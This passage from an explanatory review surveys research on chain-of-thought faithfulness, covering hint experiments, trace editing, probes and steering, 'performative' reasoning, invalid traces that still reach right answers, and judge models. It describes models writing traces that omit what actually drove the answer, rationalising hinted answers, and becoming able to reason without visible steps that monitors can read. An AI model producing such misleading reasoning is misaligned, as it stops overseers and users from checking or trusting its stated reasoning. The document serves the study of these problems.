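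The planted text for code and maths was also weaker. People who reviewed a sample of the planted text approved 90% overall, but only 13 of 20 verdicts were favourable for code and 15 of 20 for maths. A model may have ignored some of the planted reasoning because it wasn't very convincing.

When the altered output is inconsistent, the break can fall between the planted text and the model's continuation, and the model's own reasoning and answer may still agree. In legal decisions, 77% of the breaks were of this kind. For both gpt-oss models, the share across all tasks was over 85%.

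Han and colleagues' worked example of a silent correction doesn't seem to show the model correcting anything. In the example, a man advertises an auction "without reserve", then withdraws a piano because the only bid is $100. The planted reasoning treats the bid as an offer that he may refuse, which supports option D. In its own trace, the smaller gpt-oss model also concludes that the bidder has no claim, but it chooses option C, which says the seller may withdraw goods until the sale is complete, partly because the wording is typical of bar exams. Its final answer is also C, so its own trace and answer match. Both C and D are wrong under US commercial law, because a seller generally can't withdraw an item from an auction without reserve once somebody has bid.

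### The comparison of training stages

Developers often train a model on example responses (supervised fine-tuning) and then use reinforcement learning to reward right answers. Han and colleagues compared two small models at different stages of this training. MiMo-7B passed 59% of items before either stage, 60% after fine-tuning, and 46% after both. Olmo-3-7B passed 66%, 61% and 51% at the same points. They conclude that reinforcement learning on top of fine-tuning can make reasoning less faithful, probably because the reward covers only the format and the final answer.

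It's unclear whether reinforcement learning made MiMo-7B less consistent or only harder to mislead, without a breakdown of failures for the version that had only fine-tuning. The version with only reinforcement learning passed 59% of items. By the same calculation as before, it failed about 24% through inconsistency and 16% because it kept its original reasoning and answer. The version with both stages was inconsistent on only about 16%, but it scored 12 points lower because it kept its original reasoning and answer on about 37%.

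Han and colleagues scored outputs from four DeepSeek models using a reward for step-by-step reasoning from Open-R1, a public training project. Inconsistent outputs scored slightly higher on average than consistent ones (0.67 against 0.63). That reward wouldn't discourage mismatches, so a developer who wanted fewer would have to reward consistency directly.

### Whether silently rejecting an error should count as failure

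Han and colleagues fail a model that silently returns to the right answer. They want to know whether the stated reasoning "coherently governs the answer", because people may rely on that reasoning in medicine, hiring or law. If a model recommends one drug in its trace and another in its answer, a doctor can't use the trace to check the answer, even if the answer is right.

A mismatch is a good reason not to trust the trace, but not a reason to doubt that the model understands the problem. Han and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they define faithfulness separately from accuracy. They require the answer to change because they want evidence that the reasoning affects it, and an unchanged answer doesn't provide any. But a model that immediately writes "Wait no" and names the planted mistake has clearly responded to it, so an unchanged answer doesn't justify failing the model.

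Han and colleagues come close to conceding this when they discuss closed models. They couldn't insert text directly into those models' traces, so they presented the flawed reasoning as an earlier reply and asked the model to continue. On maths, GPT-5.1 passed only 13% of items, largely because it often criticised the flawed reasoning as somebody else's. They call this "factually correct" but say it breaks the assumption that the model is reasoning from the planted premise, and they leave these results out of the main comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 87%. Both models supposedly changed their reasoning or answer on more than 96% of items, which is hard to reconcile with the formula if they were catching errors, so these figures deserve little weight.

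Rejecting planted text doesn't prove understanding, though. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) describes the opposite experiment, in which researchers inserted a correct solution into models' traces. The models often questioned the solution and sometimes discarded it. A model that questions everything in its trace will reject planted errors too, without recognising them as errors.

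Whether the model mentions the error may matter less. In a sample of 3,000 traces from *Seeing Is Not Checking*, models openly corrected the false statement about the image in 431 and silently used the true fact in 1,250. They answered correctly 95% of the time after an open correction and 97% after a silent one. The similarity isn't very surprising, since both groups had avoided the false statement. But an evaluator who gave credit only for open corrections would have discarded about three-quarters of those right answers.

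A fairer test of understanding would plant both correct and flawed reasoning and compare how often the model rejects each. If it rejects 80% of the flawed reasoning and 75% of the correct reasoning, it can barely tell them apart. If it rejects only 5% of the correct reasoning and still rejects 80% of the flawed reasoning, it can usually recognise the error, whether or not it mentions it.

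## Whether a matching trace produced the answer

When the chain of thought matches the answer, either it led the model to the answer or the model wrote it to fit an answer it already had. A transcript looks the same either way, so researchers change the question, the trace or the model's internal activity, and check whether the answer changes.

### Early tests, 2023 to 2025

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a few worked examples. In one version, they reordered the examples' options so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the new question. Such biases lowered accuracy on a set of 13 tasks by up to 36 percentage points.

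One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. Without the bias, the model wrote in its trace that Rooney plays soccer and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of the game. With the bias, it wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf, and it answered (A), implausible. This trace matches and supports the answer. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly failed to mention what had influenced their choices.

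These traces were unfaithful because they left out a cause of the answer. But the model could still have used them to reach the answer. The row of (A)s might have led it to write the false claim about American football, and that claim might then have led it to answer (A).

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether answers depend on the trace. They cut traces short, inserted mistakes, reworded them, or replaced them with filler such as a row of dots. Filler didn't improve accuracy, so the extra tokens alone didn't explain the benefit of a trace. Rewording made little difference, so the useful information probably wasn't encoded in the exact wording. Writing a trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of the eight sets of questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

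Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran the hint experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, and reported it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Models mostly failed to acknowledge an answer planted in the prompt. Chen, Benton and colleagues asked each question with and without a hint, and scored only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and grading code that gave the answer away. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on which model is used to judge the traces. More recent Claude models follow wrong hints less often, but still follow some.

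Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a stated answer of 4. The model had to multiply a cosine by 5 and round down, but it couldn't compute the cosine. It wrote 0.8, which gives exactly 4, and the text alone looked like an ordinary calculation. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Anthropic found cases like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by following the computation inside the model.

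In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful traces without using planted hints, which are artificial. They asked questions in pairs, such as whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe and whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine. Sometimes a model said yes to both and justified each answer. GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory answers like these on 13% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7%, but DeepSeek-R1 did so on only 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on 0.04%. The errors tended to lean the same way across similar questions, so poor recall of facts probably doesn't explain all of them.

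This test catches only contradictions, so the low rates don't show that the other traces were faithful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found many more unfaithful traces without planted hints, as well as traces that left out important parts of a decision.

### Predicting the answer before the trace

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tried to read a model's answer from its internal activity before it had written any of the trace. They gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four kinds of yes-or-no question. For one kind, the models had to say whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a man speaking into his iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the model's internal activity at the colon.

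This activity is a long list of numbers, x. For each kind of question, Cox and colleagues used 500 training examples to calculate

w = average x before a "yes" − average x before a "no"

On a new question, they measured how closely x pointed in the direction of w. The table gives averages across the five models. AUC is the chance that a question the model goes on to answer "yes" scores higher than one it answers "no", so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

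| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AUC before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.996 |
| Acceptable behaviour | 86% | 86% | 0.996 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 72% | 82% | 0.91 |
| Ordering puzzles | 69% | 78% | 0.75 |

On the two tasks where the trace hardly helped, the answer was almost perfectly predictable before the trace began. It was much less predictable on the ordering puzzles, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers while writing. The sports questions fit this account less well, because the trace helped about as much as on the puzzles but the answer was still fairly predictable beforehand.

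Being able to predict an answer doesn't mean that the model has already settled on it. A teacher can predict that a good pupil will get 9 on the apple problem before the pupil starts the sum. So Cox and colleagues also tried to change the answer by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of w to its activity:

new x = x + αw

A positive α pushes the answer towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Steering flipped more than half of the answers that had been correct. However, a model reduced to guessing on yes-or-no questions would also flip about half of them, and equally large pushes in unrelated directions levelled off near 50%. The better evidence is that pushes along w always had a larger effect than the unrelated ones, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models.

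A steered model can reach a matching conclusion by changing the facts. In one puzzle about a golf tournament, Mel finished above Ada, who finished above Mya. A model steered towards "yes" wrote that Mel finishing above Ada "means Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada came first. In other steered traces, the facts were correct but the conclusion contradicted them. In one of these, the model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

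Cox and colleagues argue from cases like the limes that the model doesn't use the trace to reach its answer. But they added w at every token from the start of the trace, including those in the answer. Adding w during the answer could have changed it directly, so the limes case doesn't show that an unsteered model decides before it starts writing the trace.

In another of their experiments, however, they took correct responses and edited the traces to imply the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, between 52% and 78% of the answers changed, depending on the model, even though those answers had been almost perfectly predictable before the trace. On the ordering puzzles, where the answer supposedly depends more on the trace, only 18% to 40% changed. So even when a model strongly favours an answer before the trace, an edited trace can change it.

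These models had no special training in reasoning. Cox and colleagues repeated the work on gpt-oss-20b, which did have such training. They found its answer considerably less predictable on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. They suspect that such a model relies more on its trace, though a different steering method might have worked better.

### Predicting the answer during the trace

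Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. They stopped each trace at various points and estimated the final answer in three ways. They trained a probe to predict it from the model's internal activity, prompted the model to answer immediately, and used another language model, the monitor, to identify which answer, if any, the text had reached so far.

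On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe and the forced answer were often right from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how fast the probe and the monitor improved over the trace, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on the science ones. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

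Boppana and colleagues call a trace "performative" if it continues as though the question were open when the model is already confident of its answer. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The rest of the text was therefore mostly unnecessary for getting the answer, although some of it may have been checking, as when a pupil who is fairly sure of option B still goes through A, C and D before answering. A monitor reading such a trace would have to wait until the end to learn the answer.

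They also found that changes of direction, such as backtracking and "aha" moments, appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. This supports reading these changes as signs of real uncertainty, at least at the level of whole responses. It was less clear whether the prediction shifted at the same point in the response as the change of direction.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal answer with the trace step by step, using nine open models and seven benchmarks. After each step, they estimated the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 30%. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the trace yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. If a model is committed to 9 after the first line of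 an apple trace but writes 9 only in the fourth, the measures disagree on lines one to three and agree on line four.

Li, Yang and colleagues sorted about 168,000 mismatches of this kind into overlapping categories. These are mismatches in timing, so the finished trace may still match the answer. The largest category, at 58.0%, was "confabulated steps", where the trace continues but the internal estimate hardly changes. The researchers interpret these steps as text the model wrote after settling on its answer.

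The measurement doesn't fully support that interpretation. A confabulated step is defined as a mismatch in which the estimate barely changes, so the estimate could stay low or high. In 85% of these cases, the model had not met the study's own test for settling early, which requires it to commit to an answer at least two steps before the trace gives it. In the study, the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step, but the definition almost guarantees this.

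Changing the text gave better evidence. Replacing confabulated steps with other text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace off at a confabulated step left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random one. If confabulated steps tend to come late, some of that difference could be because more of the trace was left.

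An early answer also doesn't mean the trace was useless. In this study, writing a trace tended to improve accuracy most where the timing agreed least (correlation of −0.42). This relationship depended heavily on one planning benchmark and wasn't significant when the researchers compared ranks instead of raw values.

### When a dependence score measures accuracy

A simple way to test dependence is to ask each question with and without a trace. If the answers are the same, the trace supposedly wasn't needed. Lanham and colleagues used this test to compare models of different sizes:

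same-answer rate = questions with the same answer both ways ÷ all questions

They took a high rate as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. In their family of models, which ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate. They concluded that models above a certain ability write less faithful traces.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, question what this measures. Suppose a model gets 95 out of 100 questions right without a trace and 95 right with one. At most 10 questions can have a wrong answer in either condition, so the model must give the same answer to at least 90. In general,

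same-answer rate ≥ accuracy without a trace + accuracy with a trace − 1

A model that is very accurate both with and without a trace will usually give the same answer either way, so it will look unfaithful no matter how it uses its traces. If a model gets 40% right in each condition, its two answers could match at almost any rate.

Weak models can also have a high rate for an uninteresting reason. A model that can't answer the questions may just prefer the letter A, and will often choose it with or without a trace. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues asked the questions without a trace, shuffled the options and asked again:

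normalised rate = same-answer rate ÷ share of questions where the model keeps the same letter after shuffling

Smaller models looked much more faithful after this correction. The normalised rate correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74), while the original rate hardly did (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the score reveals much about faithfulness.

Some of that correlation probably comes from the correction itself, which almost automatically makes accurate models look more unfaithful. Suppose a weak model gives the same answer with and without a trace 70% of the time, and keeps the same letter 80% of the time when the options are shuffled. Its normalised rate is 0.70 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.9. A strong model follows the content of the options when they move, so with four options it keeps the same letter only about 25% of the time. If its same-answer rate is 90%, its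 normalised rate is 0.90 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6.

A more basic objection, which applies with or without the correction, is that the same-answer rate can show that a model didn't need its trace, but not that it didn't use it. A person who can work out 17 × 6 mentally might still do it on paper and read the answer off the page. The written calculation would then have produced their answer, even though they would have got 102 without it.

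### Copying the last line

Other tests change part of a trace and see whether the answer changes. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that many of these tests mostly measure whether a model copies the last answer it reads. For example, a researcher might take the trace "23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9." and change the last line to "The answer is 10." If the model then answers 10, it may have simply copied the number, so the result doesn't show that the model did the important work in the last step.

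When Garcia corrupted the last third of each trace for school maths problems, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, fell by 76 percentage points. With the answer line removed from the trace, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Another experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table shows the percentage of problems this model answered correctly.

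| | Answer line right | Answer line wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps right** | 100 | 40 |
| **Steps wrong** | 95 | 2 |

The model nearly always answered correctly when the trace's last line was correct, even if the steps were wrong. When the last line was wrong, correct steps helped only to a limited extent. The model followed a wrong last line about as often when it had written the trace itself (69% of the time) as when someone else had (63%), so confusion over other people's traces doesn't explain the result.

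The answer's position also mattered. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters followed a wrong answer at the end of the trace 59% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the same answer came in a heading before the question. Larger models followed the wrong last line less often, 48% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B, so the objection applies mainly to tests of small models.

A model that copies its answer from the last line of its trace depends on only that line. The answer will almost always match the trace, whether or not the earlier steps led to that line. A test of dependence should therefore change an early step and let the conclusion follow from the change, or leave out the conclusion.

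Garcia also stopped the 3-billion-parameter model partway through writing its own traces and asked for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after the first step, 27% after the third and 56% with the whole trace. So on these problems the steps helped the model reach an answer it didn't have at the start, even though it readily ignored correct steps when a finished trace ended with the wrong number.

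### Planted errors on easy and hard problems

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in a reasoning trace, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B continued from an edited trace about 21,000 times, always on questions it had first answered correctly.

| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
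| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the errors in the maths problems were changed numbers or operations, while the other errors were misleading statements. Jia and Mu therefore tried each kind of error on both easy and hard problems, and found that difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. Misleading statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on school maths, while numerical errors did so in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic.

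Garcia's objection applies to some of these errors, since one kind states a wrong answer outright, as in "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus". But the other kinds of misleading statement had broadly similar effects, so copying can't explain the whole pattern.

Jia and Mu's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy problems and that a monitor therefore learns nothing from the trace. The model wrote the rest of the trace itself and could redo the altered step there. If the planted line is "23 − 20 = 5" and the model continues "3 + 6 = 9", it has ignored one wrong number, but it may still have needed to write the next sum. Phan and colleagues found this kind of silent correction. Garcia's maths results, though they come from other models, also show that a model can do very badly on a problem when it doesn't write out the steps.

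Following an error isn't clear evidence that a model depends on its reasoning either. Among the general-knowledge subjects, planted errors led to wrong answers least often in high-school psychology (7.5%) and most often in global facts (53.7%). Questions about global facts depend more on memory than on a long chain of steps. When a model's recall of a fact is uncertain, a confidently worded false statement may change its answer.

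Even so, other work suggests that models use their traces more on harder problems. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes research in which traces affected the answer more when the problem required more computation and when the model had been trained to reason. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well. On hard problems, a match is therefore more likely to mean that the trace helped produce the answer, although the model might still have written some of the trace after settling on an answer.

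### What an early answer says about understanding

People often see an answer before they can justify it. A strong chess player may notice a good move at once and then check it, and a mathematician may be confident of a result long before finding the proof. We wouldn't deny that they understand the position or the theorem. A model's early answer might be guessed or memorized, but the model might also know the subject so well that the problem is easy.

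If understanding means reliable performance on new cases, it doesn't matter whether the model reached its answer before writing the trace. If it means having an internal model of the subject, an answer reached that early could even be evidence of understanding. If it means grasping the reasons for the answer, the trace still matters, but the model could grasp those reasons without having used them to reach the answer.

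An early answer makes the trace a less reliable record of how the model reached that answer. A teacher who finds a mistake in a pupil's working can usually correct it and expect better answers, but not if the pupil wrote the working to fit an answer from somewhere else. For the same reason, the trace becomes a poor guide to what the model will do on the next problem. Someone who read the trace about Wayne Rooney would expect the model to have trouble with soccer terms, when the order of the options caused the error.

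A match also becomes weak evidence of understanding if a model can write a matching trace for whatever answer it gives, because models that don't understand the problem will then produce matches nearly as often as those that do.

Even a justification written after the answer can be good evidence of understanding if a model can produce it only for correct answers. An evaluator could test this by giving the model an answer to the apple problem, sometimes 9 and sometimes 29, and asking for the working. If the model writes an equally confident trace for both, its trace for 9 is very little evidence that it understands. If it writes that 29 is wrong because the cafeteria used 20 apples for lunch, it has shown some grasp of why the answer is 9. The evaluator would have to repeat the test with unfamiliar problems, because the model may have memorized this one.

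### Frontier models in late 2026

Outsiders can't repeat most of these experiments on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 because they have neither the weights nor the full traces. Most evidence about the strongest models therefore concerns what they can do without a trace. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before answering. It rated difficulty partly by how long people take to solve each question, and recommended that companies track how much their models can do without written reasoning.

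Models seem to be getting better at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. If an older model had to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, a newer one may solve it before it starts writing. Results about whether answers depend on the trace can therefore go out of date, even if the problem and the trace look the same.

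An evaluator without access to the weights can still ask each question several times with reasoning turned off. If the model nearly always fails without a trace but succeeds with one, writing the trace probably helped it find the answer. If it succeeds both ways, a match between the trace and the answer can't show whether the trace produced the answer.

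## Whether a matching trace with a correct answer is sound

A model can reach the right answer through a chain of thought that contains a mistake. The apple trace with two cancelling errors is an invented example, but real traces also reach right answers despite mistakes. Estimates of how often this happens range from about 1% to about 32% of right answers, depending on the model, the problems and what the researchers count as a mistake.

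### A hand check from 2022

Besides the 50 traces with wrong answers, Wei and colleagues read 50 in which LaMDA 137B answered a GSM8K problem correctly. They report in the main text that two of these reached the answer by coincidence, but in the appendix they give the number as one. The example they print is about 36 penguins sunbathing in the snow. One-third go for a swim, another third go into a cave to eat, and the question is how many are still sunbathing. The model calculated that each group contains 12 penguins, then answered 12 without subtracting the two groups from 36. Its answer is right only because the remaining penguins are also a third of the total.

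Everything the model wrote about the penguins before its answer is true, so someone looking for false statements would find none. Some of the traces that Wei and colleagues accepted do contain false statements. In one, guests at a lunch leave 14 of 40 pieces of pie. The model wrote that the guests ate 14 and left 26, which is the wrong way round, but it gave the right answer, 26. In another, the model wrote that two houses had 8 windows each and then 12 each, when these are the totals for both houses together. Two more contain wrong equations, such as 60 − 1/3 = 40. So one or two of the 50 traces lacked a proper argument, and another four had an argument that a reader could follow but that was false as written.

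Wei and colleagues suspected that the model rarely reached a right answer by wrong reasoning because the problems had open-ended answers. They thought such coincidences were much more likely on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. LaMDA solved only about 14% of the GSM8K problems, presumably the easier ones, so the check provides little evidence about problems near the limit of what a model can do.

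### Problems that a program can check

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, by Ratish Puduppully and colleagues, tests harder problems without relying on anyone's reading of the trace. It uses iGSM, a collection of artificial word problems whose structure is known exactly, so a program can check every step. The facts in them are absurd. In one problem:

- each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine)
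- the number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee
- each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees
- each estuary has 2 walruses

The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. To keep the numbers small, the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing any result by 23 and keeping the remainder. The solution is

manatees in each marsh = 3 + 18 = 21

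salivary glands in each manatee = 21

organs in each manatee = 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16

organs in each marsh = 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14

and the walruses don't matter.

The checker requires a trace to define every quantity before using it, to do the arithmetic correctly, and to end with the quantity in the question. Each step must also use exactly the quantities the problem calls for. Suppose the third step added 18 to the number of manatees in each marsh instead of to the number of salivary glands in each manatee. Both numbers are 21, so the sum would still be right, but the trace would fail.

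One of the models made this kind of mistake. In its problem, the number of thalami in each stork was 7 more than the number of organs in each owl, but the model added 7 to the number of *cells* in each owl. Both numbers happened to be 0, so the sum was 7 either way and the final answer was correct. If each owl had had 2 organs and 5 cells, the model would have got 12 instead of 9. The trace agreed with the answer and contained no arithmetic errors, so a reader could find the mistake only by checking the trace against the problem.

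Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch, always on valid traces, using problems that take up to 15 operations. They then tested one of the models on 4,096 problems at each of several levels, including longer problems than any in its training data. The table gives percentages. The last column is the share of invalid traces that passed every syntax and arithmetic check and failed only when the program compared them with the problem.

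| Operations needed | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces that looked fine on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 0.5 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 7.5 | 78.1 |
| 21 | 77.8 | 12.5 | 63.2 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 21.4 | 55.1 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 31.6 | 51.2 |

Training for twice as long made little difference. On the hardest problems, the share of right answers with an invalid trace was still 29%.

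At 23 operations, 377 of the right answers had a trace in which a step used the wrong quantity but everything else looked fine. In 234 of them, the wrong quantity still led to the right value, as with the owls. In 119, the model got a wrong value and later multiplied it by zero. In 20, the mistake carried through to the end without changing the answer. In one of these, the model got 15 animals for a national park instead of 6. The next quantity was 5 more than that number, and the answer was 9 times the difference between the two. That difference is 5 whatever the number of animals, so the model got 9 × 5 = 45, which becomes 22, the right answer.

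Wrong steps probably leave the final answer correct more often here than in ordinary maths, because zeros are so common. The correct answer is 0 in about 15% of the problems. The 31.6% also includes slips that a teacher would forgive, such as writing a capital U for a quantity the trace had called u. If we count only the traces that looked fine on their own, the figure for the hardest problems is about 16%. But the checker also misses some real mistakes, because it doesn't check how a step combines its quantities. It passed one trace that multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in each lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in each crocodile. That trace's answer was wrong, but others with similar mistakes may have reached the right one.

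A valid trace was still a good sign of a right answer. Even on the hardest problems, 94% of valid traces came with a right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. But a right answer became an unreliable sign that the trace was valid.

### Training on other problems' traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces that couldn't be valid. Some models learned from traces belonging to different problems. Others learned from traces in which the researchers had randomly shuffled the words and numbers of the opening sentences and left the rest intact. None of these models wrote a valid trace. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

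| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model that learned from other problems' traces answered 82% of familiar problems correctly. When asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, ending at 0, and then gave the correct answer, 11. But the 82% average is high because most of the familiar problems were short. The model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. On longer problems, it did about as well as always answering 0, which would score about 15%.

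The traces about peas and broth don't seem to have helped, since the model with no traces did slightly better at almost every length. But in the maze experiments, training on shuffled traces greatly raised accuracy. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the test problems explain the difference. The new mazes had a different layout but the same size, while the harder word problems need a longer chain of calculations, which the model can't do in one pass.

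The jumbled traces are better evidence that an invalid trace can be useful. With 30% of the sentences jumbled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, while the model without traces solved 25%. Much of that benefit may come from the intact sentences. The first few sentences of a trace tend to define the simplest quantities, which the model could probably work out without writing them down properly.

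Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a valid trace. Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on iGSM calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as evidence of planning. But those models had learned from traces with no unnecessary steps. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculate everything in the problem, only 40% of its own traces at 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps, down from 99.9%. When they changed only which quantity a problem asked for, the model trained on correct traces sometimes calculated quantities that only the original question required. This doesn't rule out planning, because on standard problems of 20 operations more than 96% of that model's correctly answered traces had no unnecessary steps.

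All these models had only 124 million parameters and were trained only on iGSM. The experiments also examined the models' text and not the computation behind it, so they can't show how the models reached their answers. Puduppully and colleagues say extending the results directly to frontier models would be unwarranted.

### Frontier models on hard physics

Results are much better for stronger models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. They chose questions that need several steps and have an exact answer, to limit recall and guessing. Each model wrote a numbered solution to every question, producing 237 traces.

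Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the traces, and two language models debated all 237. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. Of the 154 traces with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained an error.

Most of the 24 errors didn't damage the argument. In eight cases the model repaired the mistake or made it while exploring an approach. In one of these, it wrote that a certain rank was 1, calculated several steps later that it was *d*, and went back to the correct result. Seven errors were in side remarks that the answer didn't need. Another seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't change the result. In one, the same extra factor, either 1 or −1, appeared twice and cancelled.

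Only two of the 24 traces lacked a valid argument for the answer. One was for a question about a physical model of a violin with a mute on its bridge. Part of the question was whether a resonance frequency, the last in a list of three parameters, goes up or down. The language model concluded that the *amplitude* goes down and answered "down", which was correct because the mute adds mass and so lowers the frequency too. This is much like the mistake with the owls. The other question, from a theory with extra dimensions, was how many of a set of values lie below 14. The language model wrongly concluded that two of them were exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so its count was still right.

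Two out of 154 is 1.3%, although with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. Wei and colleagues' one or two out of 50 is consistent with that. The models in the physics study answered 65% of the questions correctly, not much more than the iGSM model did at 23 operations, so frequent wrong answers don't always mean that the correct ones have unsound traces. But the iGSM problems were longer than any the model had trained on, and it's harder to say how much the physics questions differed from the frontier models' training data.

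The 1.3% may also be too low. Yeadon and colleagues counted a step as an error only if it stated something false, not if it skipped a derivation or made a plausible claim without support. The penguin trace would therefore have passed, and so would a physics solution that recalled the crucial result and asserted it without proof. The labels are uncertain too. When physicists and language models had both labelled a trace, they agreed on whether it contained an error only 79% of the time, and the lead author decided the label for 16 of the 24 traces. The human labellers also had the correct answers, which could have made subtle errors easier to miss.

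Even so, the study shows why whether a trace contains an error is a poor test of understanding. Nwadike and colleagues' stricter measure, which scores a whole trace as invalid if any step fails, would reject all 24 traces. These include the one in which the model noticed its mistake about the rank, as we would hope a good student would. An evaluator has to ask whether the argument still works without the false step.

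### Judges with an answer key

Few evaluators can pay physicists to read traces, so they use judge models, often with the reference answer in the prompt. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether this helps. Eight judges looked for errors in the 237 traces, first without the reference answer and then with it. The prompt told them that the reference was correct, and warned that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step. These are the approximate average shares of traces in which the judges reported an error:

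| Trace | Without the reference answer | With the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 65% | 95% |
| Right answer, with an error | 52% | 44% |
| Right answer, no error | 35% | 24% |

Giving the judges the reference answer made them much better at finding errors in traces with wrong answers. It didn't help them find errors in traces with right answers. Their detection rate fell there, though with only 24 traces the fall could be chance. Comparing the final answer with the reference reveals that something is wrong only when the final answer is wrong.

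This can easily make a judge look better than it is. Yeadon and colleagues scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the flawed traces that a judge flags and the sound traces that it passes. With the reference answer, the judges' average rose from 0.637 to 0.796. But a simple rule that flags every trace whose answer differs from the reference, without reading any of the working, would catch 83 of the 107 flawed traces and pass all 130 sound ones:

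balanced accuracy = ½ × (83 ÷ 107 + 130 ÷ 130) = 0.888

The rule beats the average judge and would miss every one of the 24 traces that matter here.

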